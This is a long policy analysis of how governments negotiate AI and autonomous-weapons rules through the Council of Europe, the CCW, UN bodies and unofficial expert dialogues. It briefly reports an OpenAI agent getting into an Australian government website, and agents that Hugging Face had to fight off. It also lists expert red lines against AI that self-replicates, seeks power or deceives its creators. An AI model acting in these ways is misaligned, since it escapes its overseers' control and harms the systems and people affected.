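Britain's justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, signed the AI convention in Vilnius. Filkov, who presented it in North Macedonia, is also a justice minister. Lawyers from justice and foreign ministries usually lead in the Council of Europe because its conventions create legal duties that national courts may have to apply. Technology officials were also present, and one chaired the talks. But they could not, on their own, have given up the exemptions for defence and national security or decided how important an American signature was, which was a question for foreign ministries.

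The delegates in Geneva were mostly disarmament ambassadors. Thöni, for example, represents Switzerland at the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent negotiating forum there. These ambassadors take their instructions from arms control departments in their foreign ministries, which have to clear the instructions with the defence ministry. Technology ministries advise at most. If a campaigner convinced the AI officials in Japan's Cabinet Office that autonomous weapons need a binding treaty, the Japanese delegation would keep the same instructions until the foreign and defence ministries changed them.

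| Step | Council of Europe convention | Autonomous weapons talks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening talks | Committee of Ministers | All parties present, by consensus; a majority of parties can also call a conference |
| Drafting | Members, the EU and eleven non-member states | Expert group open to all parties, by consensus |
| Adopting the text | Two thirds of votes cast and a majority of members | Consensus |
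| Entry into force | Five ratifications, three of them by member states | Consent of 20 states, for a new protocol |
| Usual representatives | Justice and foreign ministry lawyers; the Commission for the EU | Disarmament ambassadors, with defence ministry advisers |

The president of a conference is also worth approaching, because he decides which compromise to put to the delegates. The parties filled the post late for the 2026 review conference. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, did not put forward a candidate when its turn came. The Western group then nominated Thöni on 17 June, five months before the conference. The parties confirmed him a week later by a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects in time.

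Voting rules affect which governments an advocate needs to persuade and what to ask of them. Under a two-thirds rule, advocates gain most by talking to undecided governments, and can leave a convinced opponent to vote no. Under consensus, another supporter adds almost nothing to the result, so advocates gain most by talking to the few governments that may object and asking them to stay silent, even if they don't support the agreement. For the next two years, the most valuable meetings on autonomous weapons are therefore in the Pentagon and the State Department, and in Moscow if officials there will listen. Meetings in Vienna or Brasília are helpful mainly for planning what to do if those meetings fail.

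### Ways around a veto

The seven states could still try to bypass the objectors without leaving the CCW. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol at any time, as UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* notes. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the UN Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views and, if a majority agrees, convenes a conference open to every state. With 128 parties, a majority is 65, and the campaign counts 66 that have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft.

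That margin is very thin, since it would disappear if two governments changed their minds, and France and Germany are plausible candidates. Article 8 also creates a legal difficulty, because it requires such a conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority can certainly start a conference, but Russia would argue that it could still block the result. Threatening to hold a conference may be more useful than holding one, because it would give delegations that want to keep the subject in the CCW a reason to compromise before 2028.

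The other possibility is a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue one if the CCW could not agree, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. A group of governments banned cluster munitions this way, negotiating the treaty between February 2007 and May 2008 after the CCW had failed to act. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch cited treaties completed in 15 months when she rejected the American proposal for a five-year process, according to RBC-Ukraine. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined the cluster munitions ban.

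Governments that want to avoid both a treaty and a veto can use the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024. Foreign and defence ministries run the summits. As at the general AI summits, no government can block the final text.

The drawback is that a major power can stay out without penalty. China endorsed the text in The Hague but not the ones in Seoul and Spain, and the United States did not sign in Spain either. REAIM still helps defence officials get used to the subject. A promise made there could later become a treaty provision, although none has so far.

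### Is consensus worth the wait?

Supporters of consensus argue that a weapons treaty achieves little unless the countries that build the weapons take part. In 2023 the United States, India, Turkey and the EU all said they wanted to deal with autonomous weapons in the CCW. A consensus forum is probably the only one where the United States and Russia would both negotiate. A treaty without them can also lose members later. Several European states have recently withdrawn from the ban on landmines because they feel threatened by Russia, which never joined it.

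The best example in favour of consensus is the CCW protocol on blinding lasers. The parties adopted it in 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually accepted it. But those lasers had limited military value, whereas armies now regard autonomy as essential, especially where an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The 1995 agreement is therefore weak evidence of what consensus can achieve now.

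Critics' first objection is how long negotiations take. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer said after the November conference, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The parties to the CCW last agreed to restrict the use of a weapon in 1996. Antena 3 reports that the CCW has produced no new weapons law for 30 years, but this overlooks a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

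Critics also say that some governments abuse the consensus rule. Before the conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus, in the organization's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The record from 2024 to 2026 supports her accusation. Russia's complaint about observers had more to do with its war in Ukraine than with any rule on autonomous weapons, yet it took up much of the only week in five years set aside for decisions. Diplomats quoted by The Guardian distinguished between the Russian delegation, which they thought was acting in bad faith, and the American one, which opposed a treaty but looked for wording that everyone could accept.

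A different voting rule would not have bound the United States or Russia, which would presumably have refused to join the protocol if the seven states had been able to win a vote in November. The other parties would have gained a stronger text several years earlier and could have applied it among themselves. The benefit depends on whether such a text would influence countries that did not join.

In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers exports of conventional weapons, at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 Trump announced that he no longer intended to ratify it. Roughly the same happens with treaties adopted by consensus,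 which major powers may also join late or abandon.

The Arms Trade Treaty also suggests that it is sensible to seek consensus before voting. Its supporters first negotiated by consensus, which gave the large exporters a reason to help write the text, and voted only when three governments refused to agree. By then, the text reflected many of the exporters' concerns. The group working on autonomous weapons could do the same, provided supporters of a text decide well before 2028 where they would take it if it were blocked and who would sponsor it.

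For an agreement on advanced AI models, consensus makes sense among the governments whose consent is indispensable, which clearly include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Giving more than a hundred other governments the same veto makes much less sense. In the CCW, Russia could stop the work of every other party, although few people would count it among the leading AI developers. Two or three governments could settle the substance first and then offer the text to the rest under a majority rule. Smaller states would resent this, as Egypt's delegation showed in November when it shouted at the president over the exclusion of several non-party states from the talks. They would be more likely to accept it if they could propose amendments and the treaty gave them something in return, such as incident warnings.

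States adopt the rules of procedure for any new negotiation at the first session or shortly before it. The delegates at that point are usually legal advisers, and campaigners are still preparing their arguments about the substance. Anyone who wants a majority rule, or a vote after a fixed period of seeking consensus, has to raise it then, because states seldom give up a veto once they have one.

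## The United Nations: resolutions, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

No government has a veto in the United Nations General Assembly. Its 193 members try to agree without voting, but any of them can ask for a vote, and then the majority wins. The Assembly has used both methods on AI since 2024. It has passed several resolutions, created a scientific panel and started a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It has not opened talks on a treaty, and its AI resolutions are only recommendations. For now, the UN is more useful for gathering support for an agreement than for negotiating one.

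### How a resolution starts

Any member state can propose a General Assembly resolution. Its foreign ministry writes a draft with its mission in New York, in effect its embassy to the UN, and the mission asks other governments to sponsor the text. The mission then submits the draft to the full Assembly or to one of its six main committees, in which every member has a seat. The First Committee handles disarmament and the Second handles economic questions, so the choice of committee largely determines which diplomats work on the text and whether it can deal with weapons.

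The sponsor usually runs the negotiations itself, in closed meetings where other missions propose changes line by line. For a large or sensitive subject, the Assembly's president instead appoints two ambassadors as facilitators, normally one from a richer country and one from a developing country. The facilitators write the drafts, so the text is not any one government's proposal.

If nobody objects to the final draft, the Assembly adopts it without a vote. Otherwise, the draft normally needs a majority of the yes and no votes, or two thirds of them if it makes recommendations on peace and security. A text that passes in a committee still needs the approval of the full Assembly, which usually votes in December.

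### One American and one Chinese resolution

In March 2024 the United States presented the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in general, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems that help countries develop. More than 120 governments, including China, sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. In July China presented a resolution on helping developing countries build and use AI. The United States sponsored it in return, and the Assembly also adopted it without a vote. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that 140 countries supported the Chinese resolution.

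Both texts covered only civilian AI and required nothing difficult of either country, which is probably why each country could sponsor the other's text. An American diplomat could still cite them as wording that both governments have accepted, but the Trump administration is unlikely to feel bound by the earlier one.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

The panel and the Dialogue came from Secretary-General António Guterres. In 2023 he created a one-year, 39-member advisory body on AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The advisers recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments wrote both ideas into the Global Digital Compact, a political declaration on digital technology that Sweden and Zambia were facilitating. World leaders adopted the Compact in New York on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the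 Future. Russia tried to amend the Pact that day and could have blocked the whole text under a consensus rule, but members voted 143 to 7 not to consider its amendment.

The Compact left open who would sit on the panel and what the Dialogue could discuss. Costa Rica and Spain facilitated several months of talks on these details, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

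During those months, the facilitators widened the exclusion of military AI from the second to the fourth draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). This change matters a great deal for safety, and it favoured governments that wanted to keep their armed forces out of the discussion. In the second draft, the facilitators mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Compact. In the third, they wrote that the resolution itself did not touch military AI, and in the fourth, of 17 July 2025, they extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue would do.

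The UN General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called it a timely and substantive step at a time when governments seldom agree. The consensus ended less than six months later, in February 2026, when the United States asked for a vote on the appointment of the panel's members and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it.

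### The scientific panel

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General nominated them and the Assembly appointed them. The panel's job, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*, is to bring together and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It cannot inspect a laboratory or demand access to a model, and it does not tell governments which policy to choose.

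Resolution 79/325 provides for the scientific panel to have two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The overlap may save work, but the panel's findings have a different standing from the report's. The General Assembly as a whole created the panel, so even countries that never attended an AI summit can treat its findings as partly their own.

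The panel's members wrote their preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. They also found that the technology was moving faster than both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. In September the panel published a short paper on loss of human control, timed for the opening of the Assembly's annual debate.

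The report will be most useful to advocates of a safety agreement when they argue with officials who doubt the danger. Few of these officials can easily dismiss a text by 40 experts whom their own government voted to appoint. The report will be less persuasive in Washington, because the American delegation voted against the panel.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired it. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars. Organisations and individuals had also made over 1,500 written submissions.

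Governments gave the Dialogue a narrow task. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a platform where governments and others discuss cooperation and share best practices and lessons. Delegates had no mandate to negotiate a treaty or set a standard. The main written result was a summary in the co-chairs' names, so no government has to defend it.

The meeting did produce some smaller results, though none concerns catastrophic risk. Guterres announced that more than 20 countries supported a network for AI training and exchange. He also called on governments to adopt a child safety pledge that would require developers to prove that products open to children are safe. Donmez (2026) reports that a proposed UN fund for AI moved to the Assembly session that began in September.

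The statements also showed where governments disagree. EJIL: Talk! notes that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law, while Japan, Turkey, and the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of developing countries) did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Many speakers asked for some coordination of rules, but hardly any proposed a forum for preventing AI from endangering peace. According to EJIL: Talk!, access to the technology is the subject on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

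That assessment is probably correct, but it does not rule out safety work, because a country that wants access to advanced AI will also need people who can test it. The second session, in New York in May 2027, could take up joint training for testers or a common form for reporting incidents without any change to the mandate. Military systems would remain outside the mandate. Guterres complained about this exclusion in his opening speech, saying that AI "does not respect that line" between civilian and military use.

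### What the votes reveal

In the table, the numbers are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Text | Result | Voted against |
|---|---|---|
| American text on trustworthy AI, March 2024 | No vote | — |
| Chinese text on capacity-building, July 2024 | No vote | — |
| Rules for the panel and the Dialogue, August 2025 | No vote | — |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
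| Military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Members of the panel, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | Paraguay, United States |
| Russian text on civilian AI, November 2026 (committee) | 79–57–42 | 57 states, including Western ones |

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records the results of the three 2025 votes on weapons. Five governments opposed all three texts: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. In 2024, under President Biden, the United States voted for the earlier version of the military AI text, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor. The 2025 version asked only for informal exchanges in Geneva. Softer wording will not win over an administration that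 votes against informal exchanges, so the sponsors lose little by asking for more.

Britain and France voted no only on the nuclear weapons resolution. In it, the Assembly demanded human control over "command, control and communications systems", which covers much more than the decision to use a nuclear weapon that Biden and Xi discussed in Lima. It could include early-warning sensors and radio links. Nuclear powers probably did not want the Assembly to pronounce on those systems, even if they keep humans in charge of the launch decision. China, however, was not among the nine opponents. A sponsor would have a better chance of winning over Britain and France if it limited the next resolution to the launch decision, and it could quote Biden and Xi.

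### Russia's text of November 2026

Until late 2026, UN members had avoided close votes on civilian AI. Russia then brought a resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue to the Second Committee. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), which relies on the Russian mission's account, says the text's 13 points affirm the UN's central role and stress technology transfer and "digital sovereignty". Going by the text alone, few governments should have objected to much of it.

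Yet fewer than half of the delegations that took part voted for it. According to the same account, other governments accused Russia during the negotiations of opening a parallel process, quoting the co-chairs' summary selectively and focusing too much on open-source technology. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov said his delegation had removed the most disputed passages. He blamed the remaining opposition on Western governments, which he said were trying to delay important decisions. Chumakov's account of the talks is the only detailed one, and he had a strong motive to present the opponents as hostile to development. Distrust of Russia since its invasion of Ukraine probably explains many of the no votes and some of the 42 abstentions.

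Nakanune's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China among the resolution's 79 supporters. Brazil and India also work with Western governments on AI, and they will vote for a text that promises access to technology even when its sponsor is isolated. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December 2026.

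A text on incident reporting would therefore need different sponsors, ideally two governments from different regions that are not rivals of Washington or Beijing, as with Costa Rica and Spain in 2025. Western governments would probably support such a text. The sponsors would have to offer India, Brazil and Egypt something in return for their votes, such as help with testing or a right to receive warnings. The United States would probably vote against anything that creates a new body, but the sponsors can win without its vote.

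### Six offices and their powers

Outsiders often write to the Secretary-General because he is the best-known official at the UN. He can convene experts, propose names, publish reports and bring any threat to peace before the Security Council, but he cannot make governments reach an agreement. Guterres has used most of these powers for AI since 2017. In September 2026 he asked governments to agree on the "responsible pacing" of AI development and on a multilateral framework for managing its risks, with independent oversight, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*.

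The Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, heads a small office that supports this work. Gill is an Indian diplomat who chaired the UN's first expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018, so he knows how such talks fail. He is the most practical contact for someone with an idea that no government has yet adopted, because his staff help prepare the Secretary-General's proposals and know which missions are interested. However, he has no authority over governments and depends on the Secretary-General for his post.

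The Assembly has its own president, and members elect a new one for each yearly session. Annalena Baerbock, a former German foreign minister, held the post until September 2026. The president appoints facilitators and co-chairs and decides much of the timetable, so the office has more influence over a new negotiation than its ceremonial reputation suggests. Baerbock also used the post to argue that governments should protect children without waiting for all 193 members, since smaller coalitions had moved climate policy forward this way.

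The International Telecommunication Union in Geneva is one of two UN agencies that work on AI with their own governing bodies and budgets. It writes technical standards and organises the AI for Good summit, which took place alongside the Dialogue. Companies and universities can join, but only governments can vote on its treaties. Its standards are voluntary unless a country puts them into law. It could standardise the format of an incident report, but its members have never asked it to judge whether a model is dangerous.

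All member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. UNESCO now helps governments assess how ready they are to apply it. Its members can also adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave at the end of December 2026, so an agreement made at UNESCO would start without the country that has the most advanced AI developers.

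### The Security Council and the heads of the AI companies

The sixth office, the Security Council, is the only one that can impose duties on every state. A decision needs nine of its 15 votes, and Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto it. Putting a subject on the agenda is much easier. A different member presides each month, and France used its turn to hold a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. A European diplomat told Reuters that the subject fell within the Council's mandate because algorithms interacting with each other might one day start a war.

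Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio briefed the members. Their requests overlapped, even though the group included competitors and a critic of the industry. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman also wanted fast and accurate incident reporting, along with common standards for measuring what models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he also asked for international reporting of serious incidents.

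Delangue told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents in July, because comparable American tools had more restrictions. His account suggests that governments may find it hard to keep advanced models away from foreigners.

The governments then restated familiar positions. Barrot wanted an international framework, and the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and better emergency response. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said public protection could not be left to technology companies. Kratsios repeated the American objection to "a global regulatory scheme" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*) and said the Council and similar bodies should share best practices instead.

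Company executives cannot propose a resolution, and a briefing does not oblige the Council to decide anything. But Amodei's narrow ban has a precedent. In 2004 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that keep terrorists and other non-state actors from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States, which has since cut back its support for much of the UN, was one of its main drafters. A similar resolution could require states to stop private groups from using AI to make biological weapons. The United States and China both say they want to keep dangerous models from such groups, and the resolution would not create a regulator.

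Russia could still veto it, perhaps in exchange for something unrelated. The larger objection is about legitimacy. Many governments disliked resolution 1540 because 15 states had in effect legislated for all the others, and they might comply slowly with a second such resolution. Even so, this option has the fewest obvious obstacles of the binding measures available at the UN.

### No successor to Guterres yet

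Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. As of 4 December, his successor was not known. The Security Council must recommend a candidate, with nine votes and no veto, before the General Assembly appoints the next Secretary-General.

The Council's tenth informal poll, on 30 November, produced no winner among eight candidates. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*, an Associated Press report, gives the results. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who leads the UN's trade body, had 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of the four came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, only one of them from a permanent member. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana also had eight in favour, and Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency,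 had seven.

The Council has decided late before, choosing Kurt Waldheim in 1971 only ten days before he took office. If it cannot agree on a candidate, some diplomats think one of the current under-secretaries-general could run the organisation for a time. When the Council could not agree in 1950, the Assembly kept Trygve Lie in office for three more years.

The delay may leave no one pushing Guterres's risk framework in the months before the New York Dialogue, because a caretaker would have little standing to launch anything new. The next Secretary-General will probably be more cautious about global AI governance than Guterres, at least in public, because the United States can veto any candidate. A new Secretary-General may also choose another envoy, so anyone who relies on Gill's office would benefit from contacts among its permanent staff as well. The panel is less exposed to the change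 because the Assembly, not the Secretary-General, appointed its members, and their terms run until 2029.

### What a universal forum can add

Critics' main complaint about the UN is that it is too slow. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, wrote after an earlier Council debate that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams". The dates support this criticism, since twenty-two months passed between the Compact and the first Dialogue, and the outcome was a discussion. The experts needed only three of those months for their report. Governments spent most of the rest agreeing on what the experts and delegates were allowed to do, so a proposal that fits an existing mandate can move far faster than one that needs a new body.

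American opposition is only a partial obstacle. The United States could not stop the panel, and the Dialogue already does roughly what Kratsios recommended to the Council, which is to share best practices. His government objects to what these bodies might become. But it can withhold money and information, and most of the companies that develop important models are American. The panel can describe the risk from a new model only to the extent that the developer has published information about it.

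The argument for including all states is that an AI accident can harm any of them. Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government website, has no leading AI developer and takes no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. The same is true of most UN members, and an incident channel between those two governments would not warn them. They need a common definition of an incident and a place to send reports, and a forum of 193 states is a reasonable place to agree on both.

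The UN General Assembly is a poor place to settle limits on AI training. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent for letting a few governments settle the substance first. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the core of the text, other states obtained changes, and the Assembly then endorsed it by 95 votes to 4. The vote showed undecided governments that most of the world expected them to join, although it did not make the treaty binding.

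The one fixed date for supporters of a wider mandate for the Dialogue is the review of the Compact, which governments agreed in 2024 to hold during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Facilitators will probably start drafting in the first half of 2027. A mission that wants the Dialogue to negotiate a reporting standard or discuss military accidents would need its co-sponsors ready by the time delegates leave New York in May.

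## How outside experts reach officials

People outside government cannot open talks between states, but they can influence the officials who do. Some send advice shortly before a decision. Others discuss a problem with foreign experts in unofficial dialogues, then brief their own governments. Others use the formal access that the UN gives to outside organisations. Outsiders have reached senior officials in each of these ways, but it is much harder to show that they changed any decisions, because most accounts come from the people who gave the advice.

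### Advice before Bletchley Park

When Rishi Sunak announced his AI summit in June 2023, his government had not yet said what the summit should achieve. GovAI, a British research organisation, held a small expert workshop on the question, without government involvement, and published the ideas before the UK government released its five objectives on 4 September. Garfinkel and Heim sorted the suggestions into six groups in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, but did not claim that the attendees agreed on them.

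| Suggested at the workshop | Official objective | Result at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statements by states, at least on extreme risks as a global priority | Shared understanding of the risks | Bletchley Declaration |
| First steps towards new international institutions | Process for international collaboration; joint research | Scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio |
| Promises from AI companies | Measures that developers should take | Agreement on testing new models |
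| Yearly summits and further talks | Process for international collaboration | South Korea and France agreed to host |
| Wider awareness of risks and policy options | Shared understanding of the risks | Hard to measure |
| Publicity for British AI policy | — | Britain announced its AI Safety Institute |
| — | Show how safe AI can do good | Mentioned in the declaration |

Most of the workshop's ideas have a counterpart on the official list, except for the boldest ones, such as asking companies to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety or to pause development if a test gave a worrying result. Several attendees also wanted China at the summit, since the G7 and the OECD would exclude it and Beijing's AI policy might soon become harder to influence. One disagreed, fearing that China's presence would make the meeting less productive. Garfinkel and Heim thought smaller side meetings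 could partly solve that problem, and Sunak did something similar on the second day, when he met a smaller group without China.

This is still weak evidence that GovAI influenced the summit. The government said its objectives built on "initial stakeholder consultation", and the technology secretary had met civil society groups the week before, but the announcement did not mention GovAI. Officials planning a summit on AI safety would probably have thought of a joint statement and shared research anyway. The workshop's main advantage was that it took place before the government published its five objectives and started approaching other governments. After that, a new idea would have had to fit under one of those objectives.

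The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, claims a more direct role. Cuéllar (2023), then Carnegie's president, wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* a week after the summit that Carnegie staff had worked with the British government behind the scenes. He said they argued for an international panel of experts and for testing models before release, and advised on how a national AI institute could succeed. All three ideas appeared among the summit's results.

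The account is self-reported, and Cuéllar does not identify the officials who took the advice. He also lists China among the governments that joined the testing agreement, although Sunak reached it in the session China did not attend. Carnegie did have unusual access, since Cuéllar says it was among the few civil society groups in the closed final session with Sunak and US Vice President Kamala Harris. It is reasonable to believe that Carnegie helped, but impossible to judge from this account how much, because several other organisations were recommending the same things.

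### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, scientists from China, the United States, Britain and other countries met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. It was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series in which senior computer scientists and governance experts write a joint statement and, at most meetings, present it to policymakers. Bengio convened the Ditchley meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University.

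IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes three later meetings. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice that September, they asked for emergency agreements between governments, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research into verifying the claims of developers and states. In Shanghai in July 2025, they focused on deception by AI systems and proposed an international body to coordinate standards for the red lines.

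The scientists met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement but does not name them. An official can express enthusiasm in a private meeting without committing to anything. However, the latest Chinese technical guidance on AI safety covers self-improvement and deception, two of the dangers on the Beijing list, and staff of the industry ministry's research academy signed the Shanghai statement. The ideas could plausibly have reached the government through these contacts, but the drafters of the guidance could just as well have taken them from published research.

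The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026. It is unclear whether it took place.

The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and became an independent non-profit in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Its director, Fynn Heide, was the only attendee named in GovAI's account of its workshop, where he argued for inviting China. Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended grants of $1,167,513 to the forum. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists another $450,000 for 2025 and 2026. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, helped host the Venice meeting.

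Berggruen also publishes the magazine Noema. Its article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957. The article credits Pugwash with influencing the 1963 test ban and later arms control treaties. If IDAIS works the same way, its organisers may wait years for a result, and historians may still disagree about how much it contributed.

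### Two series between Americans and Chinese

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is better documented than IDAIS, because the two teams published some of their work before their governments acted. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes meetings between experts on technology and national security, held in neutral countries and paid for by the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the participants discussed the first six entries of a glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". For each term, they compared what Chinese and American government agencies had already published, so that officials could see where the same word meant different things. They did not try to agree on shared definitions.

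By the spring of 2024, the two teams had also said publicly that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima that November. Brookings (2025) said it was "proud" of this. The timing is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the two leaders but does not prove that it did, because the Pentagon had already adopted the principle for American forces in 2022. American officials could have learned from the dialogue that their Chinese counterparts were likely to accept the principle, which would have been useful even though the idea was not new.

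A second series has dealt mostly with weapons. DefenseScoop interviewed two American participants for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. In one exercise, an algorithm error caused an invented country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the first country could show how it had tested the weapon. They went on to draft standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents.

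The American team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards. This is the clearest documented link between an unofficial dialogue and a government office, although it shows only that officials listened. One participant, speaking anonymously, went further and said that without such dialogues AI would probably not have been among the seven topics on which Biden and Xi announced results in 2023, because officials first had to feel comfortable recommending it to their leaders.

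### Talks between people who cannot promise anything

Officials in Washington often ask why they should care what former officials and professors agree among themselves. Ryan Hass of Brookings has heard this scepticism inside and outside government. He raised it with his colleague R. David Edelman, another former official, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

Edelman conceded that participants are not the government, but saw this as an advantage because they can explore where two countries' policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". Officials can take up an idea or ignore it. They also lack the time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies, he said, so they depend on outsiders for that work.

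His reply is convincing for new and sensitive ideas. A retired general can suggest inspecting the other side's weapons tests just to start a discussion, whereas the same suggestion from a diplomat would be an offer. But the Chinese delegation is less independent than the American one. Most Chinese participants work for state universities or institutes, so an American may be testing an idea on people who already know what their government will allow.

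Deniability also lets officials enter their own talks without using any of this work. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had met nine times before the official Geneva talks of May 2024, yet the United States sent technical experts and China sent foreign policy experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Hass called the American attempt "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. Anyone who runs an unofficial dialogue should therefore give officials a proposed agenda and attendee list, along with any agreement on substance.

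### Formal access at the United Nations

More than 6,000 organisations hold consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council. An applicant must normally have existed for at least two years. A committee of 19 governments reviews applications and can delay one by sending the applicant more questions. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited 15 years.

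Consultative status gives an organisation passes to UN buildings and the right to attend the Council's public meetings and submit written statements. It does not admit the organisation to the closed meetings where missions negotiate AI resolutions, and it does not automatically apply to the General Assembly. A new AI safety group would do better to work with an organisation that already has the status than to wait for its own.

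The Global Dialogue on AI Governance was easier to enter. Non-governmental organisations, universities and companies could attend if they obtained accreditation and registered, but individuals could not attend in a purely personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The organisers also invited governments and outsiders to help lead the thematic discussions. The co-chairs' letter of 8 June (United Nations, 2026) reports 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations.

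Anyone could also send a written submission, and more than 1,500 arrived. The form was short, and the Centre for Communications Governance (2026), an Indian research centre, had at most 300 words to explain which outcomes would make the Dialogue a success.
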